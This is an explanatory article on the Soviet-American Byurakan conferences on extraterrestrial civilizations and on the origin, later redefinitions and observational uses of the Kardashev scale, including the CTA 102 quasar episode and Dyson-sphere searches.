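# The Byurakan conferences on extraterrestrial civilizations and the Kardashev scale

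## What were the Byurakan conferences, and what did they lead to?

The Byurakan conferences were two scientific meetings on extraterrestrial civilizations, held in May 1964 and September 1971 at the Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Soviet Armenia. Only Soviet scientists attended the first. The Soviet and American academies of sciences jointly organised the second, which was the first international conference on the subject. Participants asked how many technological civilizations (societies able to send or receive signals across interstellar distances) the Galaxy might hold, and how astronomers could find one. At the 1964 conference, the radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev presented what is now called the Kardashev scale, which classifies civilizations by the power they use.

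The field has had two names. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, consists mostly of looking for signals or other traces of technology. CETI, communication with extraterrestrial intelligence, was the name used at the 1971 conference.

### Before 1964

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that the radio equipment of the day could, under certain conditions, pick up a transmission from another star. They proposed listening at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Hydrogen, the most common element in the universe, radiates at that wavelength, so any civilization with radio should know it. Kellermann (2023), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, calls this wavelength the worst choice, because hydrogen between the stars both emits and absorbs there, and a civilization with radio astronomers would keep transmitters off the band.

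Frank Drake made the first search, Project Ozma, in 1960 at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. He searched at a wavelength of 21 centimetres because the observatory was already building a receiver for hydrogen observations. When Drake pointed the telescope at the star Epsilon Eridani, it picked up a strong pulse every eight seconds. The pulses returned ten days later, and a separate antenna that was not aimed at the star received them just as strongly. They almost certainly came from an aircraft radar.

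The next year Drake and the observatory's director, Otto Struve, invited about ten people to Green Bank to discuss whether such searches were worth making. As an agenda Drake wrote down the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy now:

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R∗ is the average number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
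- ne is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species whose technology gives off detectable signs.
- L is the average time, in years, for which a civilization stays detectable.

The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilizations per year, and multiplying that rate by L gives the count, N. If one such civilization arises per century and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, N is 100. Poulain (2017) points out in *The soviet-era conference on communicating with aliens* that in 1961 astronomers had a measured value only for R∗. Drake meant the equation more to organise discussion than to yield a number. Astronomers have since learned a good deal about planets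 around other stars, but L is as uncertain as it was in 1961.

Soviet work on extraterrestrial civilizations began with Iosif Shklovsky, an astrophysicist at the Sternberg Astronomical Institute in Moscow. He published a long magazine article on interstellar communication in 1960 and a book, *Universe, Life, Intelligence*, in 1962. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau, interviewed in *The Cold War's Impact on SETI* (Cooper, 2025), regards Drake's search as the main stimulus. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (Gindilis and Gurvits, 2019) also describes a domestic stimulus. Soviet successes in space had made anything to do with space popular, and the president of the Academy of Sciences backed the book, which Shklovsky had prepared for the fifth anniversary of Sputnik.

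According to Undark (2025), the American astronomer Carl Sagan first wrote to Shklovsky about a paper Sagan had written on civilizations beyond Earth, and then took on the English edition of Shklovsky's book. Soviet restrictions hindered direct translations, and Gindilis and Gurvits write that the two men got around them by making the American edition a joint work. Sagan added many paragraphs, insisted that the edition clearly mark them as additions, and published the book under both names in 1966 as *Intelligent Life in the Universe*.

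### The meeting of May 1964

The first conference ran from 20 to 23 May 1964, under the Soviet and Armenian academies of sciences. Byurakan was a natural host because its founding director, Viktor Ambartsumian, had an international reputation and also headed the Armenian academy. Shklovsky later recalled that the organisers also wanted the ancient stones of Armenia and the view of Mount Ararat as a setting.

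Accounts disagree about who started the meeting. Darling, in *Byurakan SETI conferences (1964 and 1971)*, traces it to discussions in Shklovsky's group and names Kardashev, Shklovsky's former student, as the organiser. Kellermann's review credits another radio astronomer, Yuri Pariysky, in a single sentence. According to a 2025 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Kardashev put the conference together, Shklovsky joined in, and Hrant Tovmasyan, who led radio astronomy at Byurakan, organised it locally and edited the proceedings. The article is better evidence than Kellermann's sentence because it draws on the proceedings, Shklovsky's memoirs and letters from a surviving organiser. Pariysky did attend, though, and may well have helped.

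The conference had 13 talks, including an introduction by Ambartsumian. Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *First All-Union Conference on the Problem of Extraterrestrial Civilizations* lists 23 participants, but the list is incomplete. Nearly everyone came from physics, astronomy or engineering. Darling's description of the audience as entirely radio astronomers is slightly too narrow, since the list includes the theoretical physicist Yakov Zeldovich. Shklovsky spoke of a new science on the border of astrophysics, biology, engineering and "even sociology", yet the proceedings record no biologist or sociologist. Aleksei Gladky, from a mathematics institute in Novosibirsk, gave the only talk on language. He assumed that a message would contain the sum of the senders' knowledge, and argued that reading it would require a theory of how anyone learns a language.

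The participants preferred radio to travel for making contact. Shklovsky dismissed interstellar flight as unfeasible with existing technology. Radio signals move at the speed of light, and astronomers already knew how to detect faint ones. An estimate that the participants called very crude put neighbouring civilizations at least a few hundred light years apart. Ambartsumian added that planets differ in age by millions of years, so any two civilizations in contact would probably be at very different levels of development.

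These two points led the Soviet work in a different direction from Drake's. Drake had looked at nearby stars for a transmitter much like Earth's, and Shklovsky thought this was why he had failed. The Soviet group expected much older and more powerful senders, whose signals might cross the Galaxy or come from outside it. Kardashev's classification expressed that expectation in numbers.

The conference resolved that Soviet institutes should set up specialised departments and research groups, with a committee to coordinate them. In response, the Academy's Council on Radio Astronomy formed a section on the search for extraterrestrial civilizations. Vsevolod Troitsky chaired it, with Kardashev as vice-chairman and Lev Gindilis as scientific secretary. The proceedings, edited by Tovmasyan, were published in Yerevan in 1965 and in English translation as *Extraterrestrial civilizations* (Tovmasian,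 1967).

Groups in Moscow and Gorky began preparing searches at once. Kardashev's group in Moscow examined odd radio sources, including one catalogued as CTA 102. In 1965 Gennady Sholomitsky reported that its brightness had changed by about 30 percent within a few months. The Soviet news agency TASS reported this as an artificial signal, and foreign correspondents crowded into a press conference in Moscow. CTA 102 is a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy. The variation was real, although other observatories could not confirm it until 1972, and the variability of quasars became an important discovery in ordinary astronomy. In 1968 and 1969 Troitsky's group in Gorky searched 11 of the nearest Sun-like stars and the Andromeda galaxy and found no signal. These efforts were small, and Kaplan (1971), in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, the English edition of a 1969 Soviet collection, could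 still write that no systematic search had begun.

Nobody at Byurakan took up the subject or pursued the observing project that Tovmasyan had proposed in 1964. Two other Armenians from the conference turned to ancient astronomy instead. In 1966 the Byurakan astrophysicist Elma Parsamian visited an excavation at Metsamor, near Yerevan, saw star-like signs carved on rocks that lay along a north-south line, and concluded that people there had observed the rising of Sirius some three thousand years ago. In the 1980s Parsamian and the physicist Paris Herouni each argued that the standing stones at Karahunj had also been an observatory.

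The article in *Social Studies of Science* explains this turn by the Armenian politics of the time. National feeling was rising in the mid-1960s, and in 1965 Armenians publicly pressed for recognition of the 1915 genocide. Astronomers were among the republic's most respected scientists. According to the article, once the Academy had accepted distant civilizations as a topic for astronomy, Armenian astronomers could apply their authority to one distant in time, that of ancient Armenia. The timing fits, but Parsamian recalls a summer holiday and a long-standing interest in history, and does not mention extraterrestrials. Specialists elsewhere have disputed the age of the Armenian sites and whether they were observatories.

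### The meeting of September 1971

The second conference, from 5 to 11 September 1971, had a joint committee, with Ambartsumian, Kardashev, Shklovsky and Troitsky from the Soviet Union and Drake, Morrison and Sagan from the United States. Such cooperation was rare during the Cold War, and part of the motive was political. Charbonneau's Cambridge dissertation, *Mixed Signals*, documents that some radio astronomers in both countries believed the subject of extraterrestrial civilizations would remind people that they belong to one species, and so help bring peace.

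According to Poulain, the agenda followed the Drake equation factor by factor. Some of those factors, such as how often life begins and how long societies last, lie outside radio astronomers' expertise, so the organisers brought in biologists such as Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, the neurophysiologist David Hubel, the anthropologist Richard Lee, the archaeologist Kent Flannery and the historian William McNeill. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Charles Townes and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky also came. Other sessions covered methods of radio search, the content of messages, the consequences of contact, and large engineering works that might be visible from afar. In a July 1971 letter from Cornell University to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Sagan described the plan as largely informal, with "discussion initiators" whose only job was to start people talking.

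Darling lists 28 Soviet scientists, 15 Americans and 4 from other countries as attending, a total of 47, and cites the conference report printed in *Icarus* in 1972. Popular accounts, including Poulain's, give the attendance as 44. The total of 47 is more trustworthy because it has a breakdown and comes from a report of the time, but it is not certain. Drake (1982), in *SETI Tallinn-81*, wrote that the ten Americans at a later meeting were fewer than half the number who had attended the Byurakan one, which would mean more than 20 Americans were at Byurakan.

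Gindilis and Gurvits name the two participants who already held a Nobel Prize in 1971, Crick and Townes. Hubel won it in 1981, and the Soviet physicist Vitaly Ginzburg in 2003. Poulain counts three laureates without naming them. The Armenian Weekly lists Sagan and Drake as prizewinners, but neither ever won.

The conference participants tentatively estimated that the Galaxy contains a million technological civilizations. They conceded that the probabilities behind this figure were subjective, based on informed opinion rather than counts. They called for a search of a few hundred nearby stars with the largest existing instruments, a search for powerful sources in the nearest galaxies, designs for new telescopes (one with a collecting area of more than a square kilometre), and a system to monitor the whole sky. They suggested that spending could start small and might one day match that on space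 or nuclear research.

Kellermann, who was there, also places the change of name at Byurakan. Over Armenian cognac, he writes, Drake, Kardashev, Shklovsky, Sagan and a few others agreed that one must find extraterrestrials before communicating with them, and so replaced CETI with SETI. If they did, the decision took years to have any effect. Sagan's edition of the proceedings, *Communication with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI)* (1973), kept the old name, and so did the Soviet research programme of 1974. NASA's *The Soviet CETI Report* says instead that an American workshop and NASA's Ames Research Center adopted "SETI" to distinguish their work from the Soviet effort and to stress the searching.

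Historians still disagree about whether Soviet researchers were keener than Americans on sending messages. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) describes an article by the historian Gabriela Rădulescu on an early Soviet radar test that sent three words into space in Morse code. Rădulescu places the test in a Soviet tradition of transmitting into deep space.

### The programme of 1974 and after

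The 1974 programme was a plan to listen for signals. The radio astronomy council approved it in March of that year, and it cited the recommendations of both Byurakan conferences as its basis. It covered two kinds of sender. A civilization at roughly Earth's level would have limited power, so astronomers were to look for it around nearby stars, where they might expect narrow-band signals like those of terrestrial transmitters. A far more advanced civilization could broadcast over a wide band and from almost anywhere. Its signal would be easier to pick up but harder to tell from a natural source, so the programme set out preliminary criteria, such as a very small angular size, an odd spectrum, or unusual changes over time. Astronomers would study any source that met them more closely.

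The plans called for two large equipment projects. CETI 1, for 1975 to 1985, would have eight ground stations and two space stations to watch the entire sky continuously, and antennas trained on nearby galaxies. CETI 2, for 1980 to 1990, would add satellites with large antennas and two ground stations with about a square kilometre of collecting area. The planners warned that it would be "a great mistake" to plan for quick success, and they expected useful results for astrophysics along the way.

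Some of the whole-sky work had already begun on a smaller scale. The Gorky group listened for short pulses at five wavelengths, from 3 to 50 centimetres, at stations as far apart as Murmansk, Crimea and the Soviet Far East. A pulse from space should reach every station, unlike local interference, which should reach only one. Kardashev's group also checked whether a pulse had crossed interstellar space, where thin gas delays low radio frequencies more than high ones by a predictable amount. In 1973 the group recorded from the Caucasus, Kamchatka and the Mars 7 spacecraft. Several types of signal arrived at more than one station, and the group traced one type to the Sun and another to artificial satellites.

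Soviet and American researchers met again about once a decade. At Tallinn in December 1981, Drake found more than a hundred Soviet participants, a police escort for the delegates' bus, and papers that ranged from excellent to "preposterous", including a claim that extraterrestrials had adjusted the Earth's rotation. He blamed the weak papers on a lack of mutual criticism in Soviet science. But the Soviet side was the one with concrete plans for joint work. Troitsky was building an array of about 100 small search antennas, while the US Congress had just cut off funds for NASA's search programme. The third joint conference took place at Santa Cruz, California, in August 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

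## What does the Kardashev scale measure, and how well does it work?

Kardashev published his scale, which ranks civilizations by power use, in a five-page 1964 paper on how civilizations might transmit information. The classification takes up little of the paper. The Space.com article *The Kardashev scale* notes that most of the paper is a calculation of how strong a signal must be for radio astronomers to detect it. Kardashev wanted to know how much information a civilization could broadcast in all directions, and how far away anyone could receive it.

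### The three types

A broadcast in all directions spreads over a growing sphere, so the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance. Sending more bits per second also takes more power, because a faster signal occupies a wider band of frequencies, which lets in more background noise. The answer to Kardashev's question therefore depends on how much power the sender has, and Kardashev distinguished three cases.

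| Type | Kardashev's description | Ergs per second | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to Earth's level in 1964 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹² |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | 4 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| III | Has energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ |

Kardashev's example of a Type II civilization was one that had built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm or shell of structures that captures most of a star's light and gives it off as heat. In 1960, Freeman Dyson had proposed looking for such objects.

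To show what Types II and III could do, Kardashev imagined sending everything humanity had written. He assumed 100 million publications of a million bits each, or 10¹⁴ bits in all. A channel carrying 10⁹ bits per second across the Galaxy could send them in 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day. A library of 100,000 works would take 100 seconds to send at the same rate. The signal would still need tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy. Humanity could not have made such a broadcast in 1964, even with all its power.

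Later estimates support him on this point. If the receiver has an antenna 100 metres across, a broadcast in all directions needs about 10¹⁵ watts to be detectable at 1,000 light years, 250 times the entire power of a Type I civilization. To be detectable at 50,000 light years, it needs about 10¹⁸ watts, a few billionths of a Type II civilization's power. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, concludes that Types II and III would transmit and civilizations like ours would listen.

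That division of roles holds only for senders that broadcast in all directions. Two antennas 300 metres across, pointed at each other, could communicate over 1,000 light years with about 10⁷ watts, roughly ten times the power of the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. A Type I civilization could easily supply that much power. But it would have to know where to point its antenna, and Kardashev was interested in senders who did not know who was listening.

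Detecting a signal is also much easier than reading it, as Kardashev worked out in his 1969 chapter for Kaplan's collection. An astronomer who only wants to find a source can average its power over a wide band and over time, which suppresses the noise but destroys the message. For a transmission 10¹¹ hertz wide, averaging for ten seconds improves sensitivity by a factor of a million, so an antenna with a millionth of the collecting area needed to read the message could detect the source.

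### How long the climb would take

Kardashev also asked when a civilization like ours might reach the higher types. He assumed that its power use would grow by 1 percent a year. After t years it has then grown by a factor of 1.01ᵗ, so the time needed to grow by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln 1.01

Type II uses 10¹⁴ times as much power as Type I. At 1% growth a year, that increase would take about 3,200 years (ln 10¹⁴ / ln 1.01 = 32.2 / 0.00995). Type III uses 10²⁵ times as much power as Type I, an increase that would take about 5,800 years at the same rate.

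The calculation assumes that energy use grows at the same rate for thousands of years, without collapse, saturation or loss of interest in using more. The result also depends heavily on the rate. In 1969 Kardashev used 4 percent a year instead, which shortened the times to about 800 and 1,500 years.

By then he no longer thought such growth could last. All the power people use on a planet ends up as heat. At 4 percent annual growth, he wrote, human heat production would reach 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 125 years. He took this as roughly the most people could add without drastically changing the climate, and concluded that industry would have to move into space. There the speed of light would also limit growth. Even a civilization expanding at that speed could increase its intake of new matter and energy only as the square of time, which exponential growth eventually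 exceeds. Kardashev therefore called exponential growth a transient phase and estimated that humanity's would last about another thousand years.

By this argument, his date for Type III is too early. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even a civilization expanding at the speed of light would reach only a small part of it in 5,800 years. The date for Type II is easier to defend, since a star's energy is all in one place.

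### What happened to Type I

By Kardashev's definition, humanity was at or near Type I in 1964 and has since passed it. World power use is now about 2 × 10¹³ watts, five times his figure. Yet most popular accounts place humanity well short of Type I, because later writers changed the definition.

Carl Sagan began the change in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973). He thought the gaps between the types too wide to be useful and proposed decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷, and so on. On that scale he put the Earth at about 0.7. He gave no reason for choosing 10¹⁶ watts, but it makes an evenly spaced series in which Types 2 and 3 fall at 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. The formula that now goes by his name is

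K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the power in watts. For 2 × 10¹³ watts, log₁₀ P is 13.3. Subtracting 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. Each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1, so reaching K = 1 would take 500 times today's power, or about 620 years of growth at 1 percent.

Sagan's book does not contain the equation. The earliest version found in a literature search is in a November 2004 Wikipedia article, which cited the book as its source. Sagan also described his figures as the power a civilization could use for interstellar communication, whereas Kardashev's covered all the power it consumed.

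Later definitions of Type I refer to sunlight. In 1994 the SETI researcher Guillermo Lemarchand described a Type I civilization as one with energy equal to the sunlight falling on the Earth, which is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. In the physicist Michio Kaku's version, the civilization uses all the sunlight that reaches its planet and may also control the weather, volcanoes and earthquakes. Nielsen considers such ideas worthwhile but objects to attributing them to Kardashev. The highest of these thresholds for Type I is more than 40,000 times the lowest, so a statement that humanity has or has not reached Type I means little unless the writer says which definition applies.

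Type II has a smaller ambiguity. Kardashev described it as using the output of the civilization's "own star", but his figure is the output of the Sun, and most stars are dimmer. A civilization that captured all the light of a red dwarf with a hundredth of the Sun's output would fit his description but fall short of his figure, and Sagan's formula would rate it at about 1.86. Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, concludes that nobody should take the energy values literally, since a milestone matters only as a sign of what a civilization can do where it lives.

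### CTA 102

In the 1964 paper, Kardashev also predicted what a broadcast from a supercivilization (Type II or III) would look like, and named two radio sources that seemed to fit. These sources gave astronomers their first chance to test his ideas on real objects.

Kardashev reasoned that a sender would put most of its power at the frequencies where natural noise is weakest. *Remembering Nikolay Kardashev*, by astronomers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains that the best signal has a spectrum shaped like the noise spectrum turned upside down, so it peaks where the noise is lowest. Kardashev expected this peak near 1 gigahertz. The source should also look very small, because even a planet-sized transmitter is tiny by astronomical standards. Its signal might also vary over time. CTA 21 and CTA 102, which radio astronomers at the California Institute of Technology had recently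 discovered, both had spectra that peaked near 1 gigahertz.

Gindilis and Gurvits found that the English translation misstates the size of both sources. The Russian text puts them at less than 20 seconds of arc across, while the English text has "not less than". The error reversed one of the main reasons for suspecting that they were artificial.

In Time's *Space*, a contemporary report on the paper, Frank Drake called the idea "extremely unlikely", though he admitted that nobody could yet explain the two sources. There was already a possible natural explanation. Electrons moving at nearly the speed of light in a magnetic field give off radio waves, and if the source is compact enough, it reabsorbs the lower frequencies, which leaves a peak in the spectrum. Kellermann writes that Shklovsky and Kardashev knew this, and knew that it required sources only about a hundredth of a second of arc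 across. Both theories therefore predicted small sources.

Kardashev had predicted that an artificial source would have a notch in its spectrum, and Kellermann looked for one in a similar object, PKS 1934-63. He used a 64-metre telescope at many frequencies between 350 and 5,000 megahertz and found no notch, according to a list of searches from the SETI Institute (2018).

The variation Sholomitsky reported in CTA 102 seemed more promising. He had observed it with a Soviet space-tracking station in Crimea, an array of eight 16-metre antennas, and put its period at about 100 days. A source cannot vary as a whole faster than light can cross it, so he concluded that it was at most about 0.1 parsec (a third of a light year) across. To appear a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, a source that small had to lie within about 6.5 million light years, and it might even have been inside our own Galaxy.

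The news broke before other astronomers could check the result. Kellermann writes that a TASS reporter overheard Shklovsky and Kardashev speculating about an artificial origin, and that at the press conference Kardashev played along and did not rule it out. He adds that *Pravda* then reported that extraterrestrials were signalling the Earth. Gindilis and Gurvits say that Shklovsky himself drafted *Pravda*'s piece and that it was a short, balanced summary. Their version is more specific, and Gindilis belonged to the Moscow circle, while Kellermann was in Australia that week. CSIRO's account agrees with Kellermann's, but its wording is so similar that it adds little independent support.

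At about the same time, the astronomer Maarten Schmidt measured how much the expansion of the universe had stretched the light from CTA 102. This redshift, 1.037, placed the quasar billions of light years away. That ruled out a nearby transmitter but made the variation harder to understand, because at that distance an object a third of a light year across would have to be so bright that it should quickly radiate its energy away.

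The Cambridge astrophysicists Martin Rees and Dennis Sciama proposed a natural explanation for the variation. In their model, the radio waves come from a huge shell around the site of an explosion, and only a thin disc on the side facing the Earth varies. The blast reaches all parts of the disc at about the same time, so the disc can brighten as a whole even though it is many light years wide. The model also predicted no variation at low frequencies, and two other astronomers had found none at 178 megahertz. The shell would have to point towards the Earth by chance, with odds of about one in 300, which Rees and Sciama thought acceptable given how many such quasars astronomers might see.

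According to CSIRO, Western astronomers did not take Sholomitsky's report seriously until Richard Hunstead confirmed it in 1972. His five years of observations at 408 megahertz showed CTA 102 and three other sources varying. CSIRO attributes such low-frequency changes to "twinkling", in which thin gas between the stars disturbs the radio waves on their way to Earth, much as air makes stars twinkle. The source itself need not be changing, so the size limit based on light travel time no longer applies. CTA 102 also flares on its own, and *Catching the radio flare in CTA 102 I. Light curve analysis* (2011) describes outbursts around 1997 and in 2006.

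CTA 102 had the peaked spectrum, small size and variability that Kardashev expected of an artificial source, but it was natural. Enormous power is no more reliable as a sign of intelligence. In 1969 Kardashev put the output of another quasar, 3C 273, at about 10⁴⁷ ergs per second, 250 times his threshold for Type III. He thought it too early to call quasars artificial but wanted astronomers to keep the possibility in mind. By then he used the physical signs only to choose candidates, and looked for proof in the content of the signal. His example was a repeating 60-bit message that listed the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, followed by their sum.

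### Looking for waste heat

Radio searches can find only civilizations that transmit, but waste heat is harder to avoid than radio transmission, since a civilization that uses a star's power must radiate the same amount away. The scale is therefore useful even for civilizations that have no wish to communicate.

Kardashev's 1969 chapter describes how to look for a Dyson sphere. He considered a shell about a metre thick and as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun, which would need about half the mass of Saturn. At around 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, it would glow mostly in the infrared. The Earth's atmosphere is transparent at wavelengths of 8 to 13 micrometres, so existing telescopes could search for one from the ground, but hardly anyone had looked. Kardashev estimated that astronomers had covered at most 11 percent of the useful spectrum, measured on a logarithmic frequency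 scale, and that nearly half of the remainder lay between centimetre radio waves and the infrared.

Satellites later filled much of that gap. In 2009 Richard Carrigan published a search that covered 96 percent of the sky and could have detected a Dyson sphere with the Sun's output up to about 1,000 light years away. It found no confirmed example. That distance is about a hundredth of the Galaxy's width, so most of the Galaxy's stars were out of range.

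A Type III civilization would be visible from much farther away. Ćirković is certain that the Milky Way does not contain one, because its star formation, colours and motions match those of ordinary spiral galaxies. James Annis searched for them in other galaxies by comparing each galaxy's brightness with the brightness predicted from its rotation speed, a method that works for spirals. If a civilization had enclosed most of a galaxy's stars, the galaxy would be dimmer than predicted. In 1999 he reported no clear case among 137 galaxies.

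In a far larger survey in 2014 and 2015, Jason Wright, Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies in data from WISE, a NASA infrared satellite. They found none in which a civilization was turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. The test is weaker below that level because natural dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat. The 85 percent limit does not exclude a civilization using a tenth of the light of a galaxy like ours, though on the higher estimates of the Galaxy's brightness it would command over 10³⁶ watts, which is Type 3 by Sagan's formula.

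Astronomers have recently returned to searching single stars. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University in Sweden, reported seven candidates among about five million stars. All seven were red dwarfs that emitted more infrared light than such stars should. Radio astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, which suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were the source of the extra infrared. In 2025 sharper radio images of one candidate revealed the active core of a distant galaxy, so, as with CTA 102, a natural object had the features that astronomers were looking for.

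Ćirković argues that searches should target civilizations between Earth's level and Type III. A Type III civilization in our own Galaxy would be the easiest to find, but there is none. Civilizations at Earth's level might exist around even the nearest stars, but they are very hard to detect. He conjectures that the best targets are civilizations somewhat above Type II, which control several stars. One of these should be easier to find than the same number of stars with a separate civilization at each, because traffic and messages between the stars would add to what astronomers could see.

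### Is energy the right measure?

Many critics think the scale wrongly equates size with progress. A civilization might become more capable by using energy better, and the most advanced technology might be very small. The cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from ordinary objects down through genes, molecules and atoms to elementary particles and finally the structure of space and time. Zoltán Galántai proposed ranking them by the size of the disaster they could survive. Sagan wanted to add a letter for the amount of information a civilization holds. In a 1985 paper, Kardashev considered information and the mass of a civilization's constructions alongside its power.

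Ćirković accepts that the scale is crude, but replies that Kardashev meant it as a practical guide to what a search might find, and that it has lasted because it classifies civilizations by how easy they are to detect. The rival measures are poor guides to detectability. Astronomers could not tell through a telescope how well a distant civilization would survive a disaster. Galántai also conceded that the most robust civilizations would be those spread over the most space, which leads back to the resources that Kardashev counted.

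The reply fits the 1964 paper, in which power mattered because it determined how far a signal could carry. It does not justify using the scale to rank civilizations by how advanced they are. Total power also does not fully determine how easy a civilization is to find. A ten-megawatt beam could make a civilization at Earth's level conspicuous to one chosen star, while a civilization thousands of times more powerful that sent no signals might go unnoticed at the same distance. The scale works best for waste heat, because its detectability depends mainly on how much power a civilization uses.

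## What did the participants think becomes of technological civilizations?

Participants in the two Byurakan conferences disagreed about how long technological civilizations last and how powerful they can become. Their views determined how many civilizations they expected to find and what kind of signal they thought astronomers should look for. By 1975 Shklovsky, who had started the Soviet work, doubted that there were any other civilizations to find.

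### How long civilizations last

At the 1964 meeting, Shklovsky argued that intelligent life lasts only a short time on the cosmic scale. The radio engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov objected that Shklovsky was declaring civilizations dead before anyone had looked for them. Grigor Gurzadyan, an astrophysicist at Byurakan, asked why a civilization should not last a billion years.

The participants were arguing about L, the last factor of the Drake equation. As an illustration, if the other six factors multiply to 0.1 a year, one new detectable civilization appears every ten years, and the number that exist at any moment is a tenth of L. The distances in the table assume that these civilizations are evenly spaced through a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick.

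| L (years) | Civilizations in the Galaxy | Rough distance between neighbours (light years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁷ | 1 million | 200 |
| 10⁹ | 100 million | 40 |

If L were 10,000 years, a question and its answer would take about 6,000 years, more than half the time either side could be heard. If L were ten million years, the exchange would take about 400 years.

L is an average, and a few very old civilizations can dominate it. If 99 civilizations in 100 vanish after a century and the other one lasts a billion years, the average is about ten million years. At the same illustrative birth rate, the Galaxy would hold a million long-lived civilizations and only about ten short-lived ones. So Shklovsky could have been right about most civilizations even if Gurzadyan was right about nearly all of those that astronomers might detect.

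At this birth rate, the 1971 conference's estimate of about a million civilizations implies an L of ten million years. The estimate also depended on another subjective factor, the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. Harney (1976), reviewing the conference proceedings in *Debating Drake*, explains that chemists understood how complex organic compounds form on such a planet but not how those compounds become living things. Life might be almost certain to arise there, or so unlikely that it arose only on Earth. An error in this factor could change the estimate from a million civilizations to one.

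Even if the figure was right, the few hundred nearby stars that the conference proposed to search probably had no civilizations among them. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a million civilizations would mean at most one for every 100,000 stars. The conference also proposed looking for powerful sources in the nearest galaxies. That search would cover billions of stars at once, but it could succeed only if some civilizations had become enormously powerful.

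Charbonneau argues that fear of nuclear war shaped the discussion of L. She told Cooper in an interview that scientists asked whether civilizations inevitably destroy themselves and whether technology is the start of their decline, and that they did not discuss L dispassionately. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after Drake wrote down the equation. Charbonneau finds it hard to imagine L taking the exact form it did without the Cold War.

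Her argument is more convincing about the values people gave L than about L itself, because any estimate of how many things exist at once needs both how often they appear and how long they last. Kotelnikov and Gurzadyan also lived under the nuclear threat, and they did not reach Shklovsky's conclusion. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was one of 64 scientists who received a questionnaire before the 1971 meeting. Gindilis and Gurvits describe his answers as constructive and broadly in favour of contact, but they do not report what he thought about L.

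A civilization can also stop being detectable without dying. In a letter that Scientific American printed in 1964, Freeman Dyson pointed out that "our imagined detectors detect technology rather than intelligence". He wrote that nobody knew whether a truly intelligent society would still want or need advanced technology after millions of years. The present dominance of science and technology may be one phase in a longer history, followed by interests that nobody can now predict. A society that gave up radio after a thousand years and then flourished for a billion would count towards L only for the thousand years it used radio.

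Others looked for an astronomical limit on how long civilizations last. In 1983 the Soviet scientists Leonid Marochnik and Lev Mukhin proposed that life arises only in a narrow ring of the Galaxy, where stars orbit at nearly the same speed as the spiral arms. They took the lifetime of a civilization, L, to be the time its star spends between one arm and the next, however wisely the civilization acts.

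### How far they can grow

The Soviet group wanted to know what civilizations become over millions of years, but it had only a few thousand years of human history to go on. In the introduction to his 1969 collection, Kaplan showed that if current trends simply continued, the volume of scientific information would become infinite around 1980 and the world's population between 2020 and 2030. By about 2100, energy production would make the Earth's temperature rise without limit. Kaplan was sure that none of this would happen, but he did not know what would prevent it. He wrote that a forecast is reliable for at most about as long as the period its data cover.

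He therefore hoped to derive the future of civilizations from a general definition. In the same volume, Kardashev defined a civilization as a highly stable state of matter that gathers and analyses information in order to extract "the maximum quantity of information about the environment and itself" and to develop reactions that help it survive. Based on such definitions, Kaplan expected civilizations to develop without limit and to seek contact with one another. But Kardashev's definition already contains much of that conclusion, because it excludes any society that is content with what it knows.

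Kardashev and Troitsky, who together led the Soviet search, disagreed about whether a civilization's growth has a limit. Kardashev thought a civilization could come to use about 10³⁸ watts, comparable to the output of a whole galaxy. In papers published in 1985 and 1986, he suggested that civilizations would tend to unite in compact systems to gather their resources in a small number of objects. He called this "urbanisation" and worked through six scenarios in which civilizations unite on different spatial scales. Compactness would shorten communication times, since a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

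Troitsky held that physical and ecological limits keep civilizations well below Types II and III on the Kardashev scale. A civilization has to preserve the region around its star where it lives, and he concluded that this rules out transmitters as powerful as those types imply.

Kardashev had assumed that people could safely add heat equal to at most about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. A broadcast in all directions that is detectable at 50,000 light years needs about 10¹⁸ watts, more than 800 times that limit.

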